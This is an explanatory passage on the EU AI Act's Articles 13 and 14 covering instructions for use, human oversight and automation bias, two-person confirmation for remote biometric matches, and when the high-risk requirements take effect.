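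The EU's AI Act has binding requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, as amended up to 27 July 2026, instructions for use must state the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give specifications for the input data, which could include limits on blur and resolution. Where relevant, they must explain how to interpret the output and how to collect and read the logs.

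Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say the Act divides responsibility for this bias asymmetrically between a system's providers and the organisations that use it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

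Neither article mentions attribution maps, calibrated probabilities or review bands, so developers can choose other ways to comply. The requirements do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.
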